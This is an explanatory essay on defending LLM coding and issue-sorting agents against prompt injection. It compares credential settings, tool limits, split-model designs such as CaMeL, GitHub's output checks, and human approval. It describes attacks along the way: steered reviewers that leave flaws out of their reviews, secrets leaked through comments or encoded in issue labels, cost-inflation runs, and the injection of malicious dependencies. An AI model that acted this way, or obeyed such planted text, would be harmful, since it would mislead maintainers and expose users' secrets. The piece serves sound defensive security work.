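The one-line setting `persist-credentials: false` keeps GitHub's checkout step from leaving its token on the runner's disk. It stopped three attacks and had no drawbacks in these tests. Isbarov and colleagues advise every project that uses the checkout step to turn it on, with or without an AI agent. The setting doesn't protect the Gemini API key, which was in another process rather than on disk with the token.

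Restricting tools stopped all four thefts but broke a harmless task that needed the shell. Removing Markdown files, the format of CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, stopped every attack that used an instruction file but also broke one task. Combining all three measures broke only one task, so restricting tools and removing Markdown files probably broke the same one.

Removing Markdown files also hides legitimate documentation from the reviewer, and it would miss instructions in other formats, such as Gemini CLI's custom commands. When a contribution comes from outside, the more general solution is to exclude every file in it that can configure the agent. The vendor decides which files those are and may add more in the next release, so someone has to keep the list up to date.

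The author filter reached zero by refusing to run the agent for outsiders. It doesn't make the agent harder to manipulate, and a malicious instruction file that has already been merged would get past it. The restriction matters little to a company whose own staff write all the code, but an open-source project that wants help with outsiders' contributions loses its main reason for having the agent. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a similar default for agentic workflows, which ignore pull requests from forks unless the project owner allows them.

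The zeros may not generalize to other attacks, because the researchers selected these nine and all of them came from outsiders, the case the author filter handles best. The utility score is based on only five harmless tasks, so a single failure lowers it by 20 percentage points.

### Why restricted tools don't stop two of the attacks

A manipulated LLM reviewer can use the same tools as an unmanipulated one and leave the flaw out of its review, so a list of permitted tools can't prevent this. Removing its permission to merge doesn't prevent the misleading review either, and a maintainer may rely on that review when merging the change.

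Denial of wallet remains possible because the model has to process the pull request before it can refuse anything, and the owner pays for that processing.

In the $1.11 run from the GitInject tests, about $0.80 paid for 32,000 tokens of output and the rest paid for input. A limit on output would therefore save more than the check Isbarov and colleagues suggest, which measures the input before calling the model. A maximum of 4,000 output tokens would have cut the cost of output to $0.10 and the total to about $0.41.

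### Separating reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed in steering the model. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system around it should make it impossible for that text to cause a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer this guarantee with current kinds of models, so each of their six designs restricts what the agent can do.

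| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | Get its own document misclassified |
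| Dual LLM | One model reads but has no tools, and another acts without seeing the text | Change a value that the second model passes on unseen |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, and ordinary software runs it | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

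Willison proposed the dual LLM design in 2023. Suppose an agent has to find a customer's address in an email and send a form there. The reading model finds the address, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The acting model then directs the software to send the form to VAR1 without receiving the address itself. Any instructions in the email reach only the reading model, which has no tools. An attacker can still supply a false address, so the form may go to the wrong person.

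CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), uses the code-then-execute design. If the user asks the system to email today's schedule to their manager, the model first writes a short program that reads the calendar, has a model without tools format the entries, and emails the result to the manager. A hostile calendar entry can alter the text of the email but can't add a recipient or another step, because the model writes the program before the software reads the calendar. A system that runs an explicit program can also track where each piece of data came from and refuse to send private data to an outsider.

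The drawback is that the agent can't change its plan in response to what it reads. An agent that has to set up an unfamiliar project, for example, can't write its whole program before it has read the setup instructions. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent, the agent sees outside code only as a formal description, with method names of at most 30 characters. It never sees the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on.

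Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to ten example applications and assess the security of each by reasoning about how the designs work, not by measuring attack rates. This is a strength when the software enforces the separation between the two stages, because the result doesn't depend on how clever the hostile text is. The separation gives no protection when the stages exchange free text.

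GitLab's example of a split code review has that weakness, because the first agent passes its analysis to the second in ordinary prose. GitLab acknowledges that an injection may degrade the analysis but expects the split to keep hostile instructions from spreading. The first agent could still copy a secret from a file into its analysis, and the second would post it. The second agent's prompt also has a slot for details of the merge request, GitLab's equivalent of a pull request. If a project includes the description there, text written by a stranger reaches the agent that can post.

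### Newer tests and their trade-offs

In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences and tested eight defences. None combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency. Trustworthiness here means that a defence stops attacks and makes its decisions understandable.

The tests used tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, for instance by following instructions in a file the user has named. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 published defences, including CaMeL, can't support such tasks.

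The eight defences failed in different ways. Task Shield, which has another model check whether each action serves the user's task, made runs take about 3.1 times as long. Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls, almost eliminated attacks that made the agent use the wrong tool, but it also lowered the agent's utility score to below 0.3 when nobody was attacking. The agent ran faster with Progent than with no defence, mainly because Progent ended many tasks early. Simple changes to the prompt added almost no overhead but gave little protection.

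Defences that check tool calls did little against attacks that didn't change which tool the agent called. For instance, an agent that pays an invoice has to take the account number from the document. If hostile text gets it to use a different number, the agent still calls the payment tool, as the user wanted, so a rule about which tools it may call doesn't block the payment.

These results don't prove that the combination is impossible. All the tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old, and a newer one might resist more attacks without any defence. The eight defences tested didn't include CaMeL. The conflict is also weaker for many unattended jobs, because nobody is waiting for an answer and a run that takes three times as long may not matter. A narrow job can also give up more flexibility than a general assistant can.

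None of the 41 papers offers a way to protect availability, so owners have to rely on ordinary caps and quotas to defend against denial of wallet.

### GitHub's restricted outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows applies some of these ideas to agents that have to write comments and code. The agent proposes changes, and other software decides which of them to make:

1. Software cleans the text that triggered the run. It removes terminal control characters, disables HTML tags, replaces links to unapproved sites and cuts very long text.
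2. The agent works with read-only access and stores its proposed changes in a file.
3. A second model examines the proposals for leaked secrets, malicious code and actions outside the task. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that this check runs automatically before any change takes effect.
4. Ordinary software discards kinds of change that the owner hasn't allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes unwanted content such as links.
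5. Separate jobs make the remaining changes, each with only the permission it needs.

This stops an agent from flooding a project with comments or changing code directly, even if an attacker controls it completely. The owner loses some flexibility because the agent finishes before its changes take effect, so it can't open a pull request, wait for the automated tests and fix what failed in the same run.

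The second model is a weaker barrier than the count limits. By default it is the same model the agent uses, with different instructions, so the same text may fool both.

GitLost shows that the design can still leak private data when an agent is allowed both to read private repositories and to comment in public. A limit of one comment per run wouldn't have prevented the leak, because it took only one comment. GitHub acknowledges in its documentation that its checks on proposed changes don't correct permissions that someone has set too broadly.

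A rule that bars a run from posting publicly after it has read something private would have stopped the leak. In March 2026, four months before Noma published its test, GitHub announced plans for controls that distinguish public from private repositories and account for who wrote a text. After the test, GitHub updated its documentation to describe the risky configuration but issued no security advisory, according to Forkast. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, Noma advises giving agents minimal permissions and restricting what they can post in public.

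### The issue-sorting bot, redesigned

The bot in the first example only has to sort reports by topic and urgency, which needs much less access than it had:

1. A stranger files a report. Ordinary software checks that the account hasn't used up its daily quota and that the report has at most 8,000 characters.
2. A model reads the report. It has no tools, no credentials and no copy of the project, so it loads no instruction file. It returns three values: one of four types, one of twelve topics and one of four levels of urgency.
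3. Ordinary software checks that each value is on its list. If one isn't, the software discards the answer and marks the report for a person.
4. A short script adds the matching labels. It contains no model and never reads the report. Its token can only edit issues in this project and expires after a few minutes.
5. If ten answers in an hour fail the check, the software turns off the trigger, revokes the script's token and alerts the maintainer.

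Hostile text in a report can now affect only the labels on that report. An attacker could get a trivial complaint marked as urgent, but they could do the same by exaggerating the problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about software that ranks job applicants, where a hostile CV can raise that applicant's rank but can't lower anyone else's.

The fixed values only slow the leak of a credential, and preventing it also requires withholding credentials from the model. The three values allow 4 × 12 × 4 = 192 combinations, so the labels on one report can carry about 7.6 bits. A token of 40 random letters and digits holds about 238 bits. If the model could read such a token, an attacker could file 32 reports and have the model encode the token in their labels, much as Meged used download counts.

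The new bot is also a poor target for denial of wallet. One call with 4,000 input tokens costs $0.016 at the $4 per million used earlier, plus a tiny amount for output. A thousand hostile reports would cost about $16, compared with $13,800 for a thousand of the 50-step runs described above.

The maintainer gives up some useful features, because the bot can't summarise a report, ask a specific question or investigate a crash. It could still choose from a list of prepared replies, such as a request for the software's version number. A project can have the bot investigate crashes in a separate run, in a sandbox without credentials, and have a person read the result before anyone publishes it.

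The same approach works less well for code review. An LLM reviewer that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" can't leak much, but hostile text can still make it give the wrong answer. If a script merged every change marked "safe", the fixed format wouldn't stop a mislabeled change from reaching the project's users.

### Approval at a few irreversible steps

An owner can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a release, deleting data or sending private documents outside the company, and automate everything else. This gives that person a chance to catch mistakes that the automatic limits miss, where they would do the most harm.

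Asking a person to approve only rare, important actions also takes much less time than asking them to approve everything. If a bot sorts 200 issues a day and a person spends two minutes approving each, the approvals take more than six and a half hours a day. Approving three releases a week at 20 minutes each takes an hour a week. People may also pay more attention to rare, important decisions, as Claude Code's users seem to do when they review plans.

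A release that needs a person's approval and is ready at 6 p.m. on Friday may wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is harmless for a new feature but could be serious for a security fix, so a project needs someone on call or has to accept the wait. If nobody answers an approval request, the system should refuse the action. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass approval by making the request at night, when nobody is there to answer.

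Reducing the number of approval requests isn't enough to make approval useful. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. An approver also needs information that shows the danger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a steered coding agent that adds a reference to a malicious package in the code instead of installing the package itself. The agent never asks permission for anything alarming, and the developer installs the package later when the program fails to build.

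Even a careful person asked to approve Cline's nightly release would have done so. They would have seen the usual version number and the project's own source code, neither of which would have revealed an altered dependency in the cache.

A useful approval screen for a release would list every changed file and dependency, where each came from, and which text from outsiders the agent had read. Ordinary software should compile this list, because an agent steered by hostile text can write a misleading summary. The approval should apply to one version, identified by its hash, so that nobody can switch the contents afterwards. The agent should get the publishing credential only after the approval. If it already holds the credential, it might follow hostile instructions to publish without asking.
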